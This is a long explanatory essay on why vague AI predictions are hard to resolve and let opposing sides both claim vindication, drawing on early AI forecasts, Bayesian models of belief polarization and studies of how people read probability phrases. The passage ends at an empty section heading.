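# Vague AI predictions and how opposing sides both claim to be right

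## What makes a prediction resolvable, and how a vague one serves both sides

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, people have predicted when machines will match human thinking, which jobs they will take over and how fast they will improve. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these predictions, which also affect forecasters' reputations. But many are hard to grade because they depend on words such as "general", "agent" or "fast", which people interpret differently.

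A *resolvable prediction* is worded so that opponents can agree, after a stated date, whether it came true. If the wording is too vague for that, the result can be *dual vindication*, in which both sides cite the same outcome as proof that they were right.

### The parts of a resolvable prediction

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave an address to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contains four forecasts for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. The first is that a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.

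The table sets this forecast beside a more mundane one from 1987 about jobs in Germany. The second is taken from Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He looked for the track record of old long-range forecasts and found many of them too imprecise to grade, but he lists the German one among those precise enough.

| Part | Question | Chess, 1958 | Jobs, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
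| Event | What has to happen? | A computer becomes champion | Women hold registered jobs |
| Population | Among whom? | The world's chess players | Women aged 15 to 64 in Germany |
| Measure | What does one count? | The title, or games against its holder | Share registered as employed |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | First place | 52.0 percent |
| Date | By when? | Within ten years | In 1990 |
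| Probability | How sure is the forecaster? | Missing | Missing |
| Judge | Who or what decides? | Missing | Missing |

Even the German forecast is ambiguous, because East Germany joined the Federal Republic in October 1990 and a grader has to decide whether to count the former West Germany alone or the unified country.

An exact number does not help much if nobody can look up the answer. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Muehlhauser reports that when graders checked it, their two sources differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Forecasters call the written rules and sources that settle such matters in advance *resolution criteria*.

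A prediction can be resolved without a probability, but the probability matters for grading the forecaster. A forecaster who is right half the time was well calibrated if she said 50 percent each time, and badly overconfident if she said 90.

The chess forecast failed so plainly that its gaps hardly mattered. Its ten years ran out in November 1967, or in 1968 counting from publication. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of its chess machine, the first program to play credible chess appeared in 1962, and the programs of the 1970s won amateur tournaments but were not close to grandmaster level. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The predicted event came in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat the reigning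 champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5.

Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that no major chess organization had recognized the match as a title match. "Champion" therefore has two *readings*, or definite meanings that one can give to a loosely worded prediction. It can mean the holder of the title or whoever can beat the holder. In 1968 the prediction was false on both readings, so nobody had to choose between them.

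Simon made the other three forecasts on the same day and with the same deadline, so they make a fair comparison. He predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Sullivan tried to grade all four forecasts in 1997 and got a fairly clear answer only on chess. His best candidate for the theorem was a 1996 proof about Robbins algebras, but a person had posed that problem in the 1930s, so the program had proved the result without discovering it. He had no candidate for the music. But Simon had said in the same address that a computer in Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting, so a lenient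 grader could have called the music forecast nearly fulfilled that same evening.

When William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of his chess forecast, in the emails headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Gobet, in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon took the 1997 match as a vindication and thought 30 years instead of ten a rather small error, though the match came nearly 40 years after the address. Simon was also disappointed that brute calculation had won rather than the selective search he had worked on. Conversable Economist takes the same history as a sign that experts get carried away by their own field. The two differ over how much the missed date matters, but nobody claims a computer was champion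 in 1968. Good wording can do little more than get people to agree on whether a prediction came true, and they may still argue about what follows from it.

### How one outcome produces two winners

Take an invented case. Ana predicts that delivery robots will be common in her city within three years, and Ben says they will not. Three years later robots carry 2 percent of the city's parcels, nearly all of them downtown. Ana, who meets one every lunch break, says she was right. Ben points out that people still carry 98 parcels in every 100, and says that he was. They agree on every figure. It happened like this:

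1. The sentence had more than one reading. "Common" can mean that people often see a robot, or that robots carry a large share of the parcels.
2. Neither of them picked a reading before the date.
3. The outcome satisfied one reading and not the other.
4. Each then graded the sentence by the reading that suited them.

The same thing can happen when both have the same measure in mind. Suppose Ana would call a 1 percent share of parcels common, while Ben would want 10 percent. If the actual share is below 1 percent, both agree that Ana lost, and if it is 10 percent or more, both agree that Ben lost. They can both claim to be right only if the share falls between their two thresholds, which is why Muehlhauser allows that people can grade even a loose forecast when all reasonable interpretations of it give the same result.

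When a technology spreads gradually, it can be unclear for a long time whether a vague prediction about it has come true. One 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that, given how the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

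Philosophers call this kind of quarrel a verbal dispute. Their standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the question is whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Once they agree on the meaning, they should have nothing left to argue about.

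By that test, Ana and Ben are having a verbal dispute at the end of the three years, but it is less clear whether they really disagreed at the start. If Ana only expected a few robots downtown, and Ben only denied that they would take over the city, then they never disagreed and both were right. But if Ana expected robots to carry half of all parcels, and settled on the lunch-break reading when the numbers came in, then she was wrong and the word "common" hides her mistake. The wording of her prediction fits both cases, so telling them apart takes some record of what she meant at the time.

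Both sides can also claim to have been right when both were wrong. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring expert forecasts, recalls the American debate of the mid-1980s about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that President Reagan would drive the Soviets back toward Stalinism. Conservatives thought he could contain the Soviets but that they would never change. Neither camp expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards nearly everybody felt they had been right. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, while liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have happened anyway. Tetlock is describing the debate from memory, and he only began counting forecasts because of it. Still, his example shows a second way for both sides to claim they were right, since each camp replaced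 its forecast with a claim about causes that nobody could check.

The philosopher Karl Popper noticed something similar in Vienna in 1919. Popper (1957), *Science*, a lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*, considers one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud's theory explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, while Adler's explains both by feelings of inferiority. Every case thus counts as confirmation of both rival theories, and Popper concluded that such confirmations are worth very little. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight by a calculable amount, so the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper wrote that astrologers avoid this risk with a soothsayer's trick, which is "to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail".

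Popper's standard suits yes-or-no predictions best. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain allows for both rain and sunshine, so one day's weather cannot refute it, and testing it requires many such forecasts. Popper also saw that people can rescue a failed prediction even when it was worded precisely. He argued that Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

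### Where looseness enters

Looseness gets in at a handful of places. Most of these examples come from the forecasts that Muehlhauser collected:

- **Undefined term:** "general immunization" by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or several widely used ones.
- **Missing threshold:** "reliable weather forecasts" came with no accuracy score.
- **Unstated population:** the same forecast said they would be "in use", but not where or by whom.
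- **Open date:** Simon expected machines to handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future".
- **"May" or "could":** a thing that may happen may also not happen, so either outcome fits.
- **No probability:** "likely" covers anything from a slight lean to near certainty.

A single prediction often has several of these problems. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts to read them in context, notes that Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Whether the deadline has passed depends on whom "our" includes. Even if it has, the prediction can't be proved wrong, because Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass us. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) argue in *Superforecasting* that a forecaster who says something "could" or "might" happen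 could be saying almost anything.

A prediction with a clear date and probability is still hard to resolve if the event is vague. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted "a really useful artificial brain". He thought it was "odds on" to arrive within a century, and that if it did, the wait would be 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989 and a rough probability, which is far more than most forecasters offer. But a banker in 1985 might well have said that her computer was already a really useful artificial brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans across most mental tasks, has the same defect today, since people still disagree about what it means and how to measure it, as Science News describes in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

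### Predictions that no outcome can settle

Ana could have mended her prediction with one more clause. Other predictions stay unresolvable however clear their terms are.

The simplest vague prediction is that something will happen "eventually". If it happens, the forecaster was right, and if it has not happened yet, she can say that it still will, so she can never be proved wrong. Adding a date would make the claim resolvable, but it would then be a different claim, and perhaps one she does not believe. A very distant date is little better. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That may have been a fair statement of how little anyone knew, but if the breakthroughs never come, the prediction cannot be proved wrong until 2477.

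A warning that disaster will come "unless we act" can be tested only if people ignore it. If the government steps in and no disaster follows, the person who gave the warning credits the policy, and the skeptic says there was never any danger. To decide between them, one would have to see the world in which nobody acted. Tetlock makes the same point about the Cold War. The claim that Reagan won it rests on a guess about what would have happened under two terms of Carter and two of Mondale. But a condition doesn't by itself make a prediction untestable. Anybody could check Simon's proviso about the rules of chess by looking them up.

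Some events would leave nobody to keep score. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction at zero will never lose a point for it, because scores can be added up only if people survive. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post about estimates of existential risk, mentions forecasters who joked about betting low for this reason. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that such questions resist objective scoring and propose to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. That gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but it doesn't test whether the group as a whole is right.

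### Looseness in good faith

The vagueness may be deliberate. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) observes that well-known pundits have learned to sound as if they were making risky predictions while leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. They know the world will surprise them, and vagueness protects their credibility with the people who already agree with them.

But people can be just as vague without meaning to be. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each answered every question twice and guessed how many people in 100 would agree. Participants gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they were not picking at random, but two different people agreed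 only about half the time. They were unaware of this disagreement. Across most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to side with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

The study did not test AI vocabulary, and it dealt with judgments of likeness, which differ from applying a definition. Two people who disagree about how alike whales and penguins are may both be able to recognize a penguin. The finding that applies best to AI predictions is the misplaced confidence. A speaker who assumes that everybody means the same thing by "agent" has no reason to define it, and may discover the difference only after the date has passed and somebody else grades the prediction. Defining it also takes work. Muehlhauser warns that turning a hunch into a precise forecast often requires considerable skill and effort. He accepts that people will sometimes state the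 hunch anyway to show what they expect, knowing that nobody may ever be able to mark it true or false.

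## Probability models of people who read the same evidence differently

Suppose Ana and Ben's quarrel over the word "common" reflects a broader disagreement about whether delivery robots will replace most couriers. Ana gives this a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how much each outcome should change their estimates.

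### What a vague success is worth

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, or 4, and a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the outcome if the view is true divided by its probability if the view is false.

Ana and Ben agree that the prediction that robots will carry at least 5 percent of the city's parcels in three years has a probability of 0.9 if the broader view is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the prediction comes true, each of them should therefore multiply their odds on the broader view by 3. Ana's odds go from 4 to 12, which raises her probability from 0.8 to 0.92. Ben's go from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises his from 0.2 to 0.43.

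The prediction "robots will be common" is vague, because some reading of "common" fits almost any outcome. If people would call it true with probability 0.9 when the view is true and 0.85 when it is false, the ratio is only 1.06, and neither of them should change their belief much. About 19 independent successes of this kind would equal one success of the precise kind.

| Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Ana, from 0.80 | Ben, from 0.20 |
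|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prediction comes true | 3 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Precise prediction fails | 1/7 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Vague prediction comes true | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Vague prediction fails | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Each reads the outcome in their own favor | 3 for Ana, 1/3 for Ben | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As long as the two agree on the ratio, their probabilities must move in the same direction. Ana's odds stay 16 times as high as Ben's however much evidence arrives. Their probabilities still converge, because both approach certainty. After four precise successes, Ana is at 0.997 and Ben is at 0.95.

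In the last row, Ana and Ben no longer agree on the ratio. The outcome is again 2 percent of parcels, mostly downtown. Ana thinks this is three times as probable if her view is true, since new services start downtown. Ben thinks it is three times as probable if her view is false, since a novelty would never leave downtown. Both multiply correctly, and Ana ends up giving her view a probability of 0.92, while Ben gives it 0.08. Whether they are reasonable depends on where they got their ratios.

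### Counting the same belief twice

People may disagree because of how they remember ambiguous evidence. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models this. The world is in state A or state B, and people receive a series of signals about which it is. Some signals are clear: *a* is evidence for A and *b* is evidence for B, and each is right with a fixed probability above one half. Other signals, written *ab*, are open to interpretation. They are equally common in both states, so they carry no information. Somebody who remembered every signal accurately would ignore the ambiguous ones and eventually learn the truth from the clear ones.

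The people in the model interpret each *ab* as a sign of whichever state they currently think more likely. They remember only that interpretation, as a plain *a* or *b*, and update on it. The paper calls this "double updating" because a person's current belief counts once when she interprets the signal and again when she combines the interpretation with that same belief.

In the paper's worked example, the true state is A, half of all signals are ambiguous, and clear signals are right two thirds of the time, so each stored signal doubles or halves the odds. The table follows two people through the first eight periods, one of which brings no signal. The last column shows what the doubter would believe if he ignored the ambiguous signals.

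| Signal | Believer in A | Doubter | Doubter, ignoring *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *a* | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *ab* | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| *ab* | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| *b* | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| *a* | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| *ab* | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| *a* | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

Three of the four clear signals favored A, which should have raised the doubter's probability of A to 0.57. He ends at 0.14 because he stored all three ambiguous signals as evidence for B.

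Two such people can become permanently certain of opposite things once the ambiguous share of signals exceeds (*p* − ½)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a clear signal is right. If *p* is two thirds, the threshold is one quarter. Above the threshold, clear signals for the truth make up less than half of all signals, so a person who starts on the wrong side can keep storing more signals that support the error than signals that oppose it. The chance that two people who start on opposite sides polarize approaches 100 percent as the ambiguous share does.

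Interpreting ambiguous signals according to one's current belief is sometimes a reasonable rule. Suppose a person has to say which way each signal points, earns a point for every correct call and never learns her score. If she cares mostly about the next few calls, or is already nearly certain of the state, following her current belief is close to the best she can do. If she is patient, she does better to interpret each ambiguous signal by coin toss for a long initial period, so that her interpretations cancel out, and to follow her belief only after that. Fryer and colleagues infer that people who constantly have to take positions on ambiguous signals will polarize faster than people who rarely have to, but they leave this prediction for others to test. A columnist who comments on every product launch would be an example of someone who constantly has to take positions.

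The distortion depends on people forgetting which signals they interpreted. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2013) point out in *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, an earlier version of the paper, that a person who remembered this could undo the distortion. She could do so even if she knew only how often she had interpreted signals and in which direction.

To test the model, they recruited 608 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, their belief that human activity causes rising temperatures and that the death penalty deters murder. They then read six summaries of real research on each topic. In a pilot, other people had rated two of the six as strongly for the claim, two as strongly against it and two as in between. Participants rated what each summary showed, without being able to look back at it, and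 then rated their belief again.

Prior belief had a modest effect on the ratings. Participants with a neutral belief rated the summaries in favor of human-caused warming at about 5.4 and those against it at about −3.9. Each extra point of prior belief raised the rating of a favorable summary by 0.13 points, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about two points on a summary that both considered clearly favorable. The effect was not clearly stronger for unclear summaries. It was 0.08 points on climate and 0.05 on the death penalty, no more than for most of the clear ones. Ratings at different points of the scale are hard to compare, but this makes it harder to cite the experiment as proof that ambiguity drives the effect.

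The summaries roughly balanced out, so a person who averaged them with a prior belief should have moved toward zero or not moved at all. But 22.9 percent of participants moved away from zero on climate, 31.3 percent did on the death penalty, and 45.6 percent did on at least one topic. The paper's headline figure of over half comes from measuring distance from the group's average final belief instead, which gives 55.1 percent on at least one topic. On either topic alone, most people did not polarize. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the people who seemed to polarize may just have used the scale inconsistently.

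Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment, including theirs, can rule out Bayesian updating. The participants could always have had richer background beliefs that made their reactions correct.

### When it is reasonable to move apart

Such background beliefs can be ordinary. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Both reason correctly from the same board, but one thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

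If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, and two people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart only if another factor affects the evidence without acting through the hypothesis, as the choice of colors does in chess, and they hold different beliefs about that factor. Jern and colleagues simulated three structures of this kind with randomly drawn probabilities, in runs of 20,000 trials. The two observers' beliefs moved apart in 5 to 12 percent of trials, so divergence does not require carefully chosen probabilities.

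They then returned to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty had read one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. Many psychologists considered this plainly irrational. But suppose a supporter thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the death penalty is a deterrent and only a 0.2 probability that most experts believe it is. She also assumes that when the experts are right, 90 percent of studies point to the truth, and that when they are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to point either way.

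She assumes that if deterrence works, the experts are probably wrong and study results are like coin tosses, so two studies will often conflict. If deterrence does not work, she assumes the experts are probably right and studies are reliable, so two studies should seldom conflict. The conflicting pair therefore favors deterrence by about 1.8 to 1, which raises her probability that it works from 0.80 to 0.88. An opponent with the mirror-image assumptions moves from 0.20 to 0.12. Jern and colleagues do not claim that anyone in 1979 reasoned this way, only that the results do not rule it out.

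For their own experiment, the researchers invented diseases so that they could control what people assumed. Each of 417 participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result that supported the participant's first judgment named a common disease and the other named a rare one, so someone following Bayes' rule would dismiss the rare one and become more certain. When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain, which 40 percent did. Background beliefs pushed people in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but many did not follow it.

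People can also move apart on several questions at once. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) starts from an earlier proof that shared evidence cannot drive two Bayesians further apart on a single scale when that scale is all they are uncertain about. Suppose instead that they are uncertain about two questions, economic policy and immigration. One person gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each, and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person rises to 3/4 on both questions, and the second falls to 1/4. A split like this can last only if the evidence can never distinguish the true state of the world from at least one other. A prediction that is equally probable under both sides' views cannot distinguish between those views. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand repetitions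 would not change the odds either person gives one view over the other.

Differences in attention can polarize people, as differences in background beliefs can. In the model in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), two people who receive the same signal polarize only if one looks at just the first part and the other takes in all of it, roughly as if one read an article's headline and the other read the whole article.

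### Drift that people can see coming

A person who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect their belief to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Before the three years are up, Ana gives the 5 percent prediction a probability of 0.78 of coming true. She therefore has a 0.78 chance of ending at 0.92 and a 0.22 chance of ending at 0.36, and the weighted average of the two is the 0.80 she started with. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should already be higher.

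The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real polarization breaks this rule. He describes Nathan, who is about to immerse himself in American politics. Nathan is 50 percent confident that abortion is wrong and 50 percent confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He is therefore 50 percent confident that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics become Republicans, who accept both claims, or Democrats, who reject both. If he gives each path at least a 40 percent chance, and expects that either would leave him at least 70 percent confident that the claims are both true or both false, he should expect to end up at least 56 percent confident of this.

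In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst explains that with models like that of Jern and colleagues, a better-informed outsider can predict that two people's opinions will move further apart. The two people cannot predict this themselves, because as far as they know, they might see the opposite evidence, which would bring them closer together.

Dorst thinks predictable drift can still be rational when it is unclear how one should respond to the evidence. His example is a word puzzle. If a fair coin lands heads, Haley gets a string of letters and blanks that can be completed to make an English word, and if it lands tails, she gets one that can't. Half the time there is no word, a quarter of the time she finds one, and a quarter of the time she misses one. If she finds the word, she should be certain of heads. If there is no word and she finds nothing, her confidence in heads should drop to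 1/3. But if she misses a word, he says her confidence should rise to 2/3, because the string looks like a word even if she can't be sure that it does. On average, her confidence in heads rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

A forum reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, objects that the example never settles what Haley observes. Noticing that the string looks like a word is itself an observation, and she can assign it a probability in advance. Once she has probabilities for every combination of observation and answer, nothing is ambiguous and the drift disappears. On this account, a predictable drift is a sign of imperfect reasoning, which is understandable because nobody can keep track of that many probabilities. A commenter adds that anyone willing to trade at such odds in advance can be made to lose money for certain. Dorst maintains that the updates he defends can't be exploited this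 way.

The reply is more convincing about ideal reasoners with unlimited capacity, but Dorst may still be right about what we can expect of a person who has seven seconds to look at a puzzle. Ana can check her own reasoning without settling this. Even in Dorst's example, Haley's confidence sometimes falls. But Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin gives red, black or green, and no set of background beliefs can make him rational. If Ana would have claimed victory whether the figure was 1, 2 or 10 percent of parcels, then none of those figures is evidence for her view.

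### Blaming a side assumption

Even people who agree that a precise prediction failed can disagree about what the failure counts against, because a view yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never test a hypothesis in isolation. A failed prediction shows that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

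Probability theory offers a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for the case where the view and a side assumption together guarantee the prediction, and its failure shows only that they are not both true. If *v* is the probability of the view and *s* is the probability of the side assumption given the view, then after the failure

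new *v* = *v* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* × *v*)

Suppose the 5 percent prediction also depended on customers coming down to the curb for their parcels. Ana and Ben both gave this side assumption a probability of 0.50, whether or not the view is true. When the prediction fails, Ana's probability for the view falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and her probability for the side assumption falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Ben's falls from 0.20 to 0.11 for the view and only from 0.50 to 0.44 for the side assumption. Ana mostly blames the customers and Ben mostly blames the robots, though both have followed Bayes' rule. If they had been 90 percent sure about the customers beforehand, Ana's probability for the view would have fallen to 0.29.

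Under this formula a failure always lowers belief in the view, so Ana cannot count it in her favor as she could with "common". But she can still hold her view and honestly say that it was never properly tested. Successes can be explained away too. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, a paper on publishing study plans in advance, notes that a wrong theory's prediction may come true because a side assumption is also false. Ben could use that argument if the robots reached 5 percent.

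Such a defense can be right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, Le Verrier and Adams blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit. Le Verrier's reasoning was respectable both times because he committed himself to a planet that people could look for. Ana would have to make a similar commitment, for instance by predicting that deliveries will rise once the robots can climb stairs. Otherwise her explanation is hard to distinguish from a belief-system defense, Tetlock's name for the reasons experts give to keep a view after a forecast fails.

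### What the models leave open about AI

The participants in these experiments judged research summaries and invented diseases, and nobody asked them to grade a forecast about AI. The larger difficulty is that a dispute about AI seldom leaves enough of a record to show which model applies. Suppose a new AI system gets a high score on a test of reasoning, and two commentators each say that this confirms what they have been arguing for years. There are at least four explanations:

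- They are double updating, and each has filed an ambiguous result under their own view.
- One assumes that the system met the test questions during training and the other assumes that it did not, so they have different ratios for a defensible reason.
- They are having a verbal dispute about "reasoning".
- One of them knows that the result proves little and claims victory for the audience.

Commentators' published remarks could be identical in all four cases, because they mostly publish sentences rather than the probabilities the models use. Many of their views are also too vague to have a probability. Bayes' rule can't be applied to "AI is overhyped" until somebody says what would make it true. And an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose starting beliefs and likelihood ratios to fit almost any single reaction, so a model can rarely establish more than that a commentator might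 have been reasonable.

It would help if both commentators had written down, before the result, how probable a high score was on their own view and on their opponent's. If one of them wrote 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 to one, and later treats the score as three-to-one evidence, they have changed the ratio since seeing the result. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it, makes this easy to do without noticing.

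## Psychological studies of vague wording, hindsight and failed forecasts

Even when a forecast is written down in advance, readers can disagree about what its words mean, and the forecaster may later misremember what she meant. Psychologists have measured both problems, and Tetlock has also studied how experts explain failed forecasts.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the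 chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

These specialists had gone over the sentence together. It was their 29th estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months only seeming to agree. No attack came in 1951. One member had put the chance of an attack at 20 percent and another at 80 percent, so the first had given the actual outcome four times the probability the second had, and it should have counted in his favor. But both had approved the same sentence, and either could have pointed to it afterwards to claim he had been right.

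Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to assign a number to each phrase. They began with 11 phrases but found that they were drawing finer distinctions than their evidence could support, so they started again from the numbers and settled on five grades. "Almost certain" stood for 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" for 75 percent, give or take 12. They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that no adjective could go in front of it.

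The chart never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression of such matters. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which Kent thought let writers hint at odds without having to defend them. The poets' one strong argument, he admits, was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer defines it.

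Kent was writing almost fourteen years after the event, in support of his own chart. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey with a milder result, finding general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents mean, but much disagreement on other expressions.

### Readers who have the definitions in front of them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, did what Kent had wanted to do and included a table in its reports that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether this works. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students, 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of which were reworded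 to use "unlikely" more often. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

One group saw only the sentences. A second group could also click a button at any time to open the official table. The rest saw a numerical range printed next to each phrase. The table below combines the first two groups, whose sentences contained no numbers.

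| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Participants differed more than the medians show, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. The button made little difference. Only 6 percent of people who could open the table gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90 percent, compared with 3 percent of those who never saw it. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more, but it only reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 percent to 41 percent.

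Each person was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next, like the people who compared whales and penguins. Attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences between people in this sample, though later research on Americans found a link with ideology.

Budescu and colleagues also distinguish vagueness about how probable an event is from vagueness about what the event is. The IPCC considered it "very unlikely" that a major Atlantic current would undergo "a large abrupt transition" this century. Readers may disagree about this because they give "very unlikely" different probabilities, or because they have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. The two kinds of vagueness may interact. Participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a precise rise in sea level, though other differences between the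 sentences could explain this. Replacing "AI agents will probably transform office work" with "there is a 75 percent chance that AI agents will transform office work" makes the probability precise but leaves "transform" undefined.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and in every sample people read the phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University's summary, people usually read "very likely" as around 70 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words again brought people closer to the official meaning and also reduced the differences between languages.

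Readers' misunderstandings may be partly the fault of the official definitions. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage. His team drew up new ranges based on how Americans said they used the words in daily life. About 40 percent of estimates from British and Australian participants fell within these new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. If the same is true of other terms, many readers will probably keep using their own definition of "general intelligence" even after a company publishes an unusual one.

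### Professionals and machines

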